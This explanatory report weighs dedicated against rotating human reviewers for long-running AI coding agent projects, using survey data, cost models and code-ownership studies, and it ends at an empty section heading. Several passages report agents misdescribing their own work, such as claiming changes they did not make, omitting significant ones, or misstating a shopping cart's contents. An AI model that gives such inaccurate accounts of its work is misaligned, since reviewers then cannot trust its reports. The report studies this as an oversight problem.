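# Dedicated versus rotating human reviewers for ongoing AI agent projects

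## Two ways to staff repeated reviews of an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, such as writing and testing code, with little human direction. Many of these tasks end within an hour, but others continue on one project for weeks or months, and the people responsible for the project review the agent's work repeatedly as it grows. They can assign every review to the same person, who learns the project once, or bring in new reviewers from time to time, who must each learn the project but may notice what the first reviewer missed. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from software development, because software teams record who approved each change.

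*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an ongoing project of this kind at OpenAI. In late August 2025, a team of three engineers, later seven, started with an empty code repository and let the company's coding agent, Codex, write everything in it. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone must approve. The work drifted as it grew because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including poor ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents on a single codebase for weeks and still had to give them periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision". *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a project of the AI evaluation groups METR and Epoch AI, reports evidence that AI can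 already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

OpenAI's team let people review pull requests but did not require it, and other agents did nearly all of the reviewing. A team needs to decide which person should review only if it still wants a person's approval.

### What a reviewer checks

In a review session, a person checks the work an agent has done since the last check. The reviewer looks at the change, the agent's written account of it and the test results, all of which come with the pull request. The reviewer also has to judge whether the change fits the team's earlier decisions, and the pull request may not help much with that.

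Suppose a team decides in week 6 to store all times in a single time zone, and in week 20 the agent adds a report that stores local time. The code is tidy, and the tests pass because the agent wrote them to expect local time. A reviewer who remembers the week 6 decision sees the error at once, but any other reviewer will miss it unless they find that decision.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners matched questions about reviewing pull requests from people and from AI. For human-written changes, respondents ranked reading the description for its intent as the most time-consuming activity. For AI-written changes, that ranked fourth, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking the tests, and inspecting the surrounding files and history. Respondents also relied less on tests when approving AI-written changes. Only 24% named tests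 of the risky behavior as what most often satisfied them, compared with 41% for human-written changes, and more than half relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases.

That reasoning requires knowledge of the project. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context or business-specific constraints, more than gave any other reason. These answers are self-reported, and nobody observed the reviewers at work. Still, the complaint is specific, and a team loses this kind of knowledge when it replaces a reviewer.

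### Why review time is scarce

Agents have made code easy to produce but not equally easy to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on this, of 2,590 developers at one multinational software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Over half (56%) said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Asked about oversized pull requests, 60% said they now met them more often and 13% less often. One developer said in an interview that the trouble with large reviews is that "you have to build all this context around what's changing".

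Help from AI had not removed the problem. About 82% of respondents had used AI in their own reviewing, and they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. Newman and colleagues suspect that a heavy load leads people to use the tools, which seems likelier than the reverse. Some developers had coped by narrowing their range, in effect becoming more dedicated reviewers. Among those who answered a question about managing their attention, 30% had cut back the part of the codebase they review, and 21% had grouped related reviews to avoid switching between subjects. The survey covers a single company and only about 9% of the people invited replied, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the results.

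Records of actual work show the same pattern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company where management had ordered staff to double output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered much of the gap. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but reversals do not include defects that nobody has noticed yet. The firm had no limit on its AI spending and is probably an extreme case. But *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718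 firms that review times rose after firms adopted coding agents, and that a larger share of changes needed revision.

Reviewers have limited time and choose where to spend it. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), practitioners were more willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and an identifiable person would be responsible for the code after the merge. Learning a project also uses time that reviewers could spend checking work.

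### Dedicated and rotating reviewers

A dedicated reviewer reviews the same project at every session. Rotating reviewers each review a project for a limited number of sessions before someone else takes over. A reviewer's term is the number of consecutive sessions they serve. A dedicated reviewer's term is as long as the project, so the two arrangements are ends of a scale, and a team can choose any point between them.

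Short terms take up more of reviewers' time because each new reviewer needs hours to learn the project well enough to judge changes to it. They have to read the code, find out why earlier decisions were made, and learn which parts break easily. A handover from the departing reviewer may reduce this time, as may good records. The OpenAI team kept its plans and decision logs in the repository, mainly so that agents could read them, but a new reviewer can read them too.

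Short terms have the advantage of bringing in fresh readers, reviewers who have not reviewed the project before, however experienced they are otherwise. Long terms may also cause habituation, a decline in scrutiny that comes from repeated exposure and not from better work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports rising approval rates among people who reviewed agents' code repeatedly. The definition of habituation excludes better work because that would also raise approval rates.

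Two older professions have debated the same choice. In software, the debate is about code ownership, where a named person is responsible for part of the code. Defenders value the owner's knowledge of that part, while critics worry about what happens when the only person who understands it is away or leaves.

In financial auditing, outside accountants check a company's books every year, and the debate is over audit rotation, a rule that the company must change auditors after some years. Supporters say a long-serving auditor grows too close to the client, while opponents say a new auditor knows the business least.

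### Three meanings of rotation

People use the word "rotation" for measures that solve different problems. It usually means changing who reviews a project, which brings in a fresh reader but requires each new reviewer to learn the project's context. The new reviewer may, however, have just spent months reviewing agent-written code on another project, and so may already be thoroughly used to agents.

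A manager may also rotate a person off agent review altogether, for instance to spend a month writing code or reviewing colleagues' work. This helps a reviewer who has grown too used to agents' output in general, a problem that moving to another agent's project would not fix. The project they leave still needs a new reviewer, who has to learn the project.

A team can also add a second reader without replacing the standing reviewer, who keeps the project knowledge and can answer the newcomer's questions. The team pays for both people's time at any session where both read, but it doesn't need the second reader at every session. Evidence that adding a second reader catches more errors therefore does not directly support replacing the standing reviewer.

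### Two senses of independence

The usual argument for a new reviewer is that the person is independent. "Independent" has two senses, and a new reviewer can be independent in either sense without being independent in the other.

Two reviewers' misses are statistically independent if one reviewer missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time and their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the second reviewer overlooks exactly what the first does, both will miss it 30% of the time, and the second review catches nothing new. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, since some errors are hard for anyone to see. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an agent's change that fixed the intended problem but would have introduced a fault in how people viewed their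 mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after the code had gone in. Two reviewers who don't know each other could miss a fault like that as easily as two who do.

The calculation also assumes that both people look at the same work, but under rotation each change usually has only one reviewer. A newcomer who arrives in week 21 and reads only that week's change does not recheck the work from weeks 1 to 20. Learning the project requires reading some of that older work, so part of the time spent gaining context may also serve as a second inspection, provided that the newcomer reads the old code critically.

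Independence of interest means that a reviewer has no loyalty, stake or earlier approval to defend. A dedicated reviewer loses some of this independence with every session. By week 21, the agent is building on twenty weeks of work that the reviewer approved, and reporting a fault may mean admitting that they missed it in week 8. A new reviewer has no such record at first, but starts to build one as soon as they approve something.

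A replacement reviewer has no earlier approval to defend, but one who comes from the same team, has the same training and learns the project from the predecessor's notes is likely to share the predecessor's blind spots. A security specialist whose bonus depends on the product's launch date may well see errors that the first reviewer could not, but has a reason to keep quiet about them. A team that wants both kinds of independence has to look at where the new reviewer comes from and what they stand to gain, as well as whether they are new.

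### A running example

Suppose an agent works on one software project for 40 weeks, with one 3-hour review session a week. A new reviewer needs 12 hours to learn the project before judging any change to it. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. A small, well-documented project might take far less time to learn, and an old, tangled one far more. For simplicity, the first reviewer also needs the 12 hours, and that figure stays the same as the project grows.

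The sessions take 120 hours regardless of who attends them. A dedicated reviewer also spends 12 hours learning the project, for a total of 132 hours. If reviewers rotate every ten sessions, the project needs four reviewers, who together spend 48 hours learning it, and the total is 168 hours. If they rotate every four sessions, it needs ten reviewers, and the total is 240 hours, half of them spent learning the project.

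For the median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 12 hours is more than a week's reviewing. Replacing one dedicated reviewer with four who each serve ten sessions takes 36 extra hours, or about four to six weeks of that developer's review time. The extra time is worthwhile if the newcomers catch enough problems that the dedicated reviewer would have missed, but the same 36 hours would also allow twelve more sessions with someone who already knows the project.

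## Acquiring project context, keeping it current and passing it on

The 12 hours of learning in the running example have to cover the project's requirements and architecture, the reasons for past decisions, the weak spots in the code and how the agent tends to behave. A team can document much of this, but people mostly pick up the rest by being present as the work happens.

### What a reviewer learns

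Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own work queues while thinking aloud. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer gathered context before inspecting the code. Reviewers used the change's title and description in 21 reviews, the issue tracker in 11 and the discussion attached to the change in 10. In a fifth of the sessions, they also had to open other pull requests. Reviewers who had helped plan a change needed to gather much less context. One said that the review then comes down to "does this match my expectation of what would happen or not". Another, who approved every change to one project, moved through the code without stopping to work anything out, but said that an entirely new kind of change could still take an hour.

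Documents preserve requirements and architecture fairly well, and the code shows how the parts currently connect, but the reasons for decisions are easier to lose. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) summarizes research in which software engineers needed the rationale for a change more than any other information, and got it mainly from the change's description. But a description explains only one change. A newcomer in week 20 can see from the code that the project stores times in a single time zone, and still not know whether the team chose that deliberately in week 6 or the agent happened to do it that way. One line in a decision log would answer this, but only if someone in week 6 thought it was worth writing.

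Weak spots are even harder to write down. A bug tracker lists the faults people reported, but usually not the ones a reviewer stopped before the merge. Those survive as comments on old pull requests that nobody is likely to read again. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) interviewed developers at the Swedish software company WirelessCar. Five of them said they introduce newcomers to the code through hands-on work. "The experience is the way to go", one said. The developers also attributed most bugs to a poor understanding of the whole architecture, although this was their impression and not a count.

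Reviewers also use what they know about the author. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), one reviewer noticed that a change came from a colleague who had run the firmware test framework for years, and concluded that it would include tests. Reviewers can learn some of an agent's habits too. The engineers at OpenAI learned that Codex copied whatever patterns it found, and a reviewer who knows this can look for bad patterns spreading. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) seems to overstate the problem when it says that a language model's competence is too random and uneven for reviewers to learn its strengths and weaknesses as they would a human author's. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watched their agents at work, but they noticed trouble when a run took abnormally long or went through too many turns. Only someone who has seen ordinary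 runs can tell what is abnormal. A team could write these habits down too, but both the list and a dedicated reviewer's memory may be wrong as soon as the team moves the agent to a new model.

### Paying for context more than once

The earlier totals of 132 hours for one reviewer and 168 for four assumed that people learn the project once and stay informed. They don't, because the agent keeps changing it. Let C be the hours needed to learn the project, n the number of sessions a reviewer serves, and d the share of the context that goes stale between one session and the next. The reviewer spends C hours before the first session and dC hours catching up before each of the others, so the time spent on context is

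C + (n − 1)dC.

If C = 12 and d = 0.1, catching up takes 1.2 hours a week. Over 40 sessions, a dedicated reviewer spends 12 + 39 × 1.2 = 58.8 hours on context. With 120 hours of reviewing, the total is about 179 hours. If four reviewers serve ten sessions each, each one spends 12 + 9 × 1.2 = 22.8 hours on context, and the total rises to about 211 hours. If a new reviewer comes every week, no time goes to catching up, but each of the 40 reviewers spends the full 12 hours acquiring context, and the total is 600 hours.

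Each change of reviewer replaces a catch-up of dC hours with a full C, so it adds C(1 − d), or 10.8 hours here. The more the agent changes between sessions, the smaller that difference becomes. Suppose the agent works twice as fast. If 90% of what a reviewer knows used to survive a week, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% does now, and d rises from 0.1 to 0.19. (This assumes that the second half of the week's changes does as much damage to the remaining knowledge as the first half did.)

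| Share going stale between sessions (d) | One reviewer, total hours | Four ten-session terms, total hours | Extra hours for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 168 | 36 (27%) |
| 0.1 | 179 | 211 | 32 (18%) |
| 0.19 | 221 | 250 | 29 (13%) |
| 0.5 | 366 | 384 | 18 (5%) |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

When d = 1, the agent has changed everything that mattered since the last session, so the dedicated reviewer knows as little as a new reviewer would. A fast agent therefore makes rotation look less burdensome mainly by giving the dedicated reviewer more to catch up on.

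Some evidence suggests that agents' code changes quickly. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 6,618 from people. Later pull requests modified 14.4% of the files that agents had added and 3.4% of those that people had added. Among modified files, the median time to modification was less than a day for the agents' files and more than three weeks for the people's. Developers or agents later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had introduced, typically after 3 days, compared with 4.1% of those that people had introduced, typically after 34 days.

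These figures don't give a value for d. Most of what the agents added stayed unchanged, and the agents did more documentation and testing, which tend to change often no matter who writes them. A function that an agent adds on Monday and deletes on Thursday also takes none of a weekly reviewer's time, because it is gone before the session starts.

The formula leaves out several things. A dedicated reviewer learns about changes by reviewing them, so part of the weekly 1.2 hours probably falls within the 3-hour session. The project also grows. If the reviewers who arrive in weeks 11, 21 and 31 need 15, 18 and 21 hours to learn it, the four reviewers spend 66 hours on initial learning instead of 48. Both points make rotation compare less favorably on time than the table shows. However, even a dedicated reviewer has to get back into the project after a week of other work. One WirelessCar developer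 told Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson that a three-minute interruption meant losing 20 minutes.

Apart from any effect on hours, stale knowledge can lead a reviewer to make wrong decisions. Suppose the team reverses its week 6 decision in week 15, and the dedicated reviewer misses the meeting. The reviewer will then confidently reject code that correctly follows the new decision, while a newcomer who has just read the current decision log will not.

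### When the only informed reviewer leaves

A dedicated reviewer may resign, fall ill or move to another team. An unplanned departure adds no more hours than a planned rotation, since the successor needs the same 10.8 extra hours. If the chance of a departure during the 40 weeks is 20%, the expected addition is about 2 hours, far below the 32 that four planned terms would add, so avoiding those 2 hours isn't a good enough reason to rotate reviewers. The larger loss is whatever the reviewer never wrote down, which the successor can't relearn.

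Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020) studied how the choice of reviewers affects this risk in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*. They asked whether a tool that recommends a reviewer for each pull request could spread knowledge before people left. They counted the files at risk, meaning those that at most one current developer had written or reviewed. Tools that assigned reviews to the files' owners concentrated knowledge in a small core group and increased the number of files at risk by up to 65%. A tool that favored people who had something to learn and were likely to stay reduced that number by 29%, but it also reduced reviewers' expertise by 26%, which Mirsaeedi and Rigby judged unacceptable. Their own tool, Sofia, recommended an expert unless some of the files were at risk, in which case it recommended a learner. It reduced files at risk by 28% and raised expertise by 6%.

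The same researchers and two more colleagues extended the method in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023). They replayed the history of five projects with more than 80,000 reviews. For each pull request, the simulation replaced one actual reviewer with the person a tool recommended. It replaced the same reviewer for every tool tested, so the tools differed only in whom they chose. The researchers then compared the results with the actual history on three measures: how many of the files under review the reviewers already knew, how unevenly the work was spread, and how many files were at risk.

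LearnRec, a tool that favors people who don't yet know the files, lowered expertise by 41%. TurnoverRec, which also factors in who is likely to stay, lowered it by 24%. SofiaWL, a version of Sofia that also accounts for workload, did better on all three measures, raising expertise by 3% and reducing the concentration of work by 12% and files at risk by 28%.

Of these, LearnRec comes closest to rotating reviewers for its own sake, and its result is discouraging. SofiaWL suggests that a team can protect itself by bringing in a learner only where few people know the code. These simulations use past records, so they can't show which faults the substitute reviewer would have missed or caught. They also count a person as knowing a file once that person has reviewed it.

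Agent-written projects also start from a worse position because only the reviewer knows the code after a change, whereas when a person writes the change, both the author and the reviewer know it. If the same person reviews every week, every file in the project is at risk by this measure from the first day.

Occasionally adding an extra reviewer is another way to spread knowledge. In the simulations in *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer*, adding one to just 1.9% of pull requests reduced files at risk by 42%, and adding one to 16.6% reduced them by 82%. The first result took so few pull requests because the tool could pick out those where an extra reviewer would help most. A project where one person has reviewed everything has no such small group, so the same reduction in risk would probably require adding a reviewer to more sessions.

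Former reviewers make poor backups because their knowledge of the project goes out of date. If 10% of what a reviewer still knows goes stale each week, about 35% is current after ten weeks away and about 12% after twenty. Former reviewers may also have left the company. *Characterizing the Prevalence, Distribution, and Duration of Stale Reviewer Recommendations* (2024) tested five reviewer recommendation tools on three open-source projects and found that 12.6% of their wrong suggestions named people who had already left the project.

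### Handing over by written record and by overlap

The easiest way for a team to hand over a project is to keep a record as it works. A useful entry gives the decision, the reason, the rejected alternatives and the date, because a newcomer who knows only the decision can't tell when the reason for it no longer applies. Entries about weak spots can be shorter, such as "the import job has broken three times, check it whenever the date format changes." A reviewer who spends ten minutes updating the record after each weekly session will have spent less than 7 hours by week 40, and everyone who arrives later, including the agent, can use it.

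People forget to update records, and a newcomer has to know that an entry exists before looking for it. Records also contain only what somebody realized they knew at the time. Few reviewers would think to write down that the agent's explanations get longer when it is unsure, even if they relied on this pattern.

A departing reviewer can pass on some of that by overlapping with the successor for a few sessions. The successor sees which files the departing reviewer opens first and which of the agent's statements they check. Audit firms do much the same when an incoming partner shadows the outgoing one. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed that reviewers who had taken part in earlier discussions had less to look up, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

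Two shared sessions of 3 hours add 6 hours to each changeover, so they save time only if they cut the newcomer's 12 hours of separate study by more than half, which is a lot to expect from two meetings. The better reason for overlap is that the newcomer learns things they wouldn't have found by studying alone. But overlap isn't possible if the first reviewer leaves suddenly. A newcomer who spends two sessions learning where an experienced colleague looks will also probably neglect the same places that colleague does. The pair can limit this by reading the change separately and comparing notes only afterwards.

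### Do AI briefings make rotation cheap?

A new reviewer can now ask an AI system to explain the project. If that halved the time needed to learn the context to 6 hours, each change of reviewer would add 5.4 hours instead of 10.8, and four reviewers would need only 16 hours more than one. Dedicated reviewers would also save time, because they could ask the same system to summarize each week's changes.

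Developers liked the idea in the second part of the WirelessCar study, where Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson gave ten of them an AI assistant in two forms. One opened the review with a summary and a list of suggestions, and the other waited for questions. Six developers preferred the opening summary, two preferred to ask, and two had no clear preference. The developers found the summary most useful in unfamiliar code, and several thought it would help someone joining a new team. Those who knew the code well were more inclined to keep control and ask questions. The assistant sometimes invented requirements that weren't in the project's data, or missed parts of files it should have read.

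Measured savings have been harder to find. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said that an AI review tool saved them time. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) observed 29 developers in 72 reviews of programs with planted faults. Those who started from a ChatGPT review were not significantly faster than those who started without a review, and they didn't find more of the planted faults. That model is now old, and a finished review differs from a briefing, so the result is only a reason not to take the saving for granted.

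Hospitals offer a closer comparison, since a discharge summary allows the next doctor to take over a patient they have never met. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians completed the task. Those who edited AI drafts finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner than those who wrote from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they took longer on referrals. These times cover writing the documents, not reading them. None of these studies timed a newcomer learning a whole project, so they don't establish how much time a briefing saves.

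An AI summary can be as good as what a busy professional writes. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revising accounts of 100 hospital stays changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports more mixed results from a Dutch hospital, where eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. The AI versions were about as correct and more concise, but less complete. The clinicians fully trusted 85.3% of the AI versions and 95.5% of the physicians' versions.

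Omissions matter more for a handover than that small difference in completeness suggests, because a newcomer can check a briefing's statements against the code but has nothing to check when one is missing. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patients' charts reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. The summaries did contain some invented facts; one described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the notes had said "moderate".

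*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's summaries reflect what code actually does. The researchers had a model summarize a program before and after they changed its behavior in one small place, and a person checked whether the two summaries showed the change. In one case, they altered a function to return the last item in a list instead of the smallest, and GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. Across 150 altered versions of human-written programs, the change showed up in 49.3% of GPT-4's summaries and 85.3% of GPT-5.2's.

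That is a large improvement between two models, and newer ones probably do better still. But GPT-5.2 still left out about one change in seven, in programs far smaller than a project that has run for 20 weeks. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on programs of different complexity, and its success rate fell from 76.5% on single functions to 17.3% on multithreaded programs. They didn't repeat that test with GPT-5.2.

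Agents' accounts of their own work are mostly accurate. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7%, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share may well be higher, because their automatic method missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labeled sample. They also sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong by type of error. In 45% of these, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22% it left out significant ones. Omissions are more dangerous than false claims, because a reviewer who looks for a claimed change will quickly discover that it is missing, but nothing prompts the reviewer to look for a change the agent left out.

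A project briefing also has to cover much more than a single pull request. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents described individual commits, the small steps within a pull request, better than people did, but were very slightly worse at summarizing the pull request as a whole. This small difference is weak evidence that agents may also be worse than people at summarizing 20 weeks of work.

### When the reviewed agent writes the briefing

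The agent that did the work is the obvious one to ask for a briefing, since it can search the repository and may have notes from earlier weeks. But it is the worst source to depend on, because its briefing can omit the same things it forgot while working. Suppose the agent has lost track of the week 6 decision on time zones. It adds the local-time report in week 20, and when a new reviewer arrives in week 21 and asks for a briefing, it doesn't mention the decision. The code is tidy, the tests pass and the fluent briefing is consistent with both, so the newcomer has no sign that anything is missing.

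General accuracy figures understate this problem. A briefing might cover 95% of the team's decisions and still be nearly useless for catching the agent's mistakes, if the agent overlooked the other 5% and so breaks them. The newcomer's interests are still independent of the agent's, but what they miss now depends on what the agent missed. The team has spent 10.8 hours on a new reviewer who sees the project much as the agent does. A dedicated reviewer who reads the same briefing can at least compare it with what they remember.

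People don't reliably correct for this by being careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and in which users took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who had asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the cart held two.

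The researchers then designed a better display, showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent had been right. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the group was small and the tasks were short questions. Still, a good-looking briefing may carry the same risk for a team, helping newcomers learn faster and feel more confident without making them more accurate.

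Saving time in this way can lose more time later. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) simulated a reviewer, itself an AI model, that trusted a drafter too much. It saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases, up from none. Assuming each such error took 600 minutes to deal with, the average loss was 135 minutes per draft. No people took part and the researchers chose the 600-minute figure, so only the method of calculation carries over. In the running example, a briefing that saves a newcomer 6 hours loses time on average if it adds a 10% chance of missing an error that would take more than 60 hours to fix.

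A team can keep most of the benefit by showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests this order. In its experiment, developers who started from ChatGPT's list kept largely to the places it had flagged. As a group they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started without a list. One developer at WirelessCar worried about getting "a bit colored" by the assistant's suggestions, and another wanted to hand in a report before seeing the AI's.

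A new reviewer could likewise read the requirements and the decision log, then part of the code, and write down what looks wrong before opening the briefing. The departing reviewer can also correct the AI's draft of the briefing before leaving. This might take an hour, and it is the best chance of catching omissions, because only the departing reviewer knows what the briefing should contain. The corrections also reintroduce that reviewer's view of the project, which is another reason for the new reviewer to read some of the code first.

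## What reviewers who know the code catch

The hours that reviewers spend learning a project are worthwhile only if people who know it catch faults that others miss. Researchers have looked for this effect in the defects found in code with many or few regular contributors, and in the comments that reviewers leave on proposed changes.

### Code ownership and defects

In this research, a developer's ownership of a piece of code is the share of its changes they made. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) measured ownership of each compiled file, such as a .dll or an .exe, in Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted anyone who made less than 5% of a file's changes as a minor contributor. They then compared each file's number of minor contributors and its top contributor's share with its failures before and after release.

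Wilson (2011) reproduces the correlations in a review with the same title as the paper. A correlation of 1 means that the measure and the failures rank the files in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that files scoring higher on the measure tended to fail less.

| Measure of each file | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
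|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Number of all contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Top contributor's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the code | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Files with more minor contributors had more failures. In the first three columns, the number of minor contributors correlated with failures more strongly than any other measure Microsoft collected, although in Vista after release it did so only slightly more strongly than size did. The last column is low partly because many Windows 7 files had no reported failures yet.

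Bird and colleagues found more failures where there were more minor contributors, even after controlling for the known influences on quality. The controls matter because big, busy files attract minor contributors and also fail more, so some correlation would appear even if those contributors never made a mistake. Bird and colleagues recommended that teams review minor contributors' changes more closely, and that these contributors talk to someone who knows the file before changing it.

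Other studies of code ownership don't all agree. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by the same group, reported that ownership and failures were related in Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, but more strongly in some than in others. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects, and its results raised doubts about whether ownership affects quality in general. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* then examined four Microsoft products by file and directory and found the correlation again.

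The difference may arise because open-source projects accept many small contributions from outsiders, which someone who knows the code then reviews. A count of who wrote the changes omits that reviewer's work.

### Counting reviews as ownership

*Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) also counted reviewers. It covered six releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and included only modules where every change had been reviewed. Each change's reviewers split one unit of credit equally. A person's reviewing share was their total credit divided by the module's number of changes, so someone who reviewed 30 of 100 changes, always with one other person, had a share of 15%. The cutoff between major and minor was again 5%.

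Between 67% and 86% of the people who contributed to a module reviewed its changes but wrote none of them. Between 13% and 58% of those who would be minor contributors by authorship alone were major contributors when their reviews were also counted.

Modules with defects after release tended to have a larger proportion of people who had neither written nor reviewed much. This held in five of the six releases after the researchers controlled for factors such as the module's size and how much it had changed. In four releases, the estimated risk rose steeply once such people made up more than half of those involved. Modules with a larger proportion of people who wrote little but reviewed a lot were less likely to have defects, also in four of the six releases. The dedicated reviewer of an agent's code is an extreme case of this second group, because they write none of the code and do nearly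 all of the reviewing.

The two results amount to one, because the two proportions were too closely correlated for the researchers to put both in the same model. They left out the number of contributors for the same reason, which is a more serious weakness. Shares add up to 100%, so a module with 40 reviewers can have at most 19 with more than 5% each. The results therefore don't show whether defects come from people who know little about a module or from having many people work on it.

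Even taken at face value, the result is an argument only against very short terms. In the running example, four reviewers serving ten sessions each would each do 25% of the reviewing, and ten serving four sessions each would each do 10%, so all of them count as major reviewers. If a team brought in a new person every week, each of its 40 reviewers would do 2.5% and count as minor.

### How familiarity changes review comments

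For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven Microsoft developers to rate review comments they had received. They defined a comment as useful if the change's author judged that it helped improve the code. This included bug reports and remarks about spelling or indentation, but not praise or questions asked only to understand the code. The researchers then trained a program to classify 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. It relied mainly on whether the author later changed the code within one line of the comment, and it was wrong about 17% of the time.

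When reviewers had reviewed a file before, 65% to 71% of their comments on it were useful, depending on the project, compared with 32% to 37% for people reviewing it for the first time. The share rose over roughly the first five reviews and then leveled off between 70% and 80%. Having changed the file mattered less. The largest difference was at Bing, where 71% of comments from people who had changed the file were useful, compared with 60% from people who hadn't. At Exchange, the figures were 63% and 62%. People who had changed a file ten times did no better than people who had changed it once.

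If reviewers of an agent's project improved at the same rate, with each session counting as one review, a dedicated reviewer would spend 35 of the 40 sessions at the higher level. Four reviewers with ten-session terms would spend a combined 20 sessions at that level, and reviewers with four-session terms would never reach it. The real difference may be smaller, because a newcomer who has studied the project for 12 hours already knows something about it. Since improvement levels off early, familiarity alone gives a team little reason to prefer a 40-session term to a 20-session one.

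The first-time reviewers at Microsoft probably included many new hires, because many teams there let new developers review code before allowing them to change it. New hires' comments were the least useful in general. Bosu and colleagues examined each factor separately, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from not knowing the file and how much from inexperience. A fresh reader with ten years' experience on other projects might do much better than the 32% to 37% suggests. Reviewers from outside the author's team did slightly better than teammates in all five projects, which suggests that a replacement reviewer can come from another team if they then learn the code.

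In *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, Rahman, Roy and Kula (2018) found a much smaller gap at another company. They labeled 1,116 comments by hand, counting a comment as useful if it led to a change within ten lines. People who had reviewed the file before wrote 87.2% of the useful comments and 84.5% of the others. These figures imply that 56% of their comments were useful, compared with 51% of those by people reviewing the file for the first time. People who had changed the file did slightly worse than people who hadn't (54% versus 57%).

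*What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023) found no detectable link between how useful reviewers' comments were and how often they had reviewed the particular file or their share of its code. The study sorted 2,500 comments from Nova, one of the OpenStack projects, into 18 categories and asked developers to rate examples from most of them. A comment scored zero if the code's author rejected or ignored it, and otherwise received the average rating for its category. Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project wrote comments that scored higher.

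### Why the results conflict

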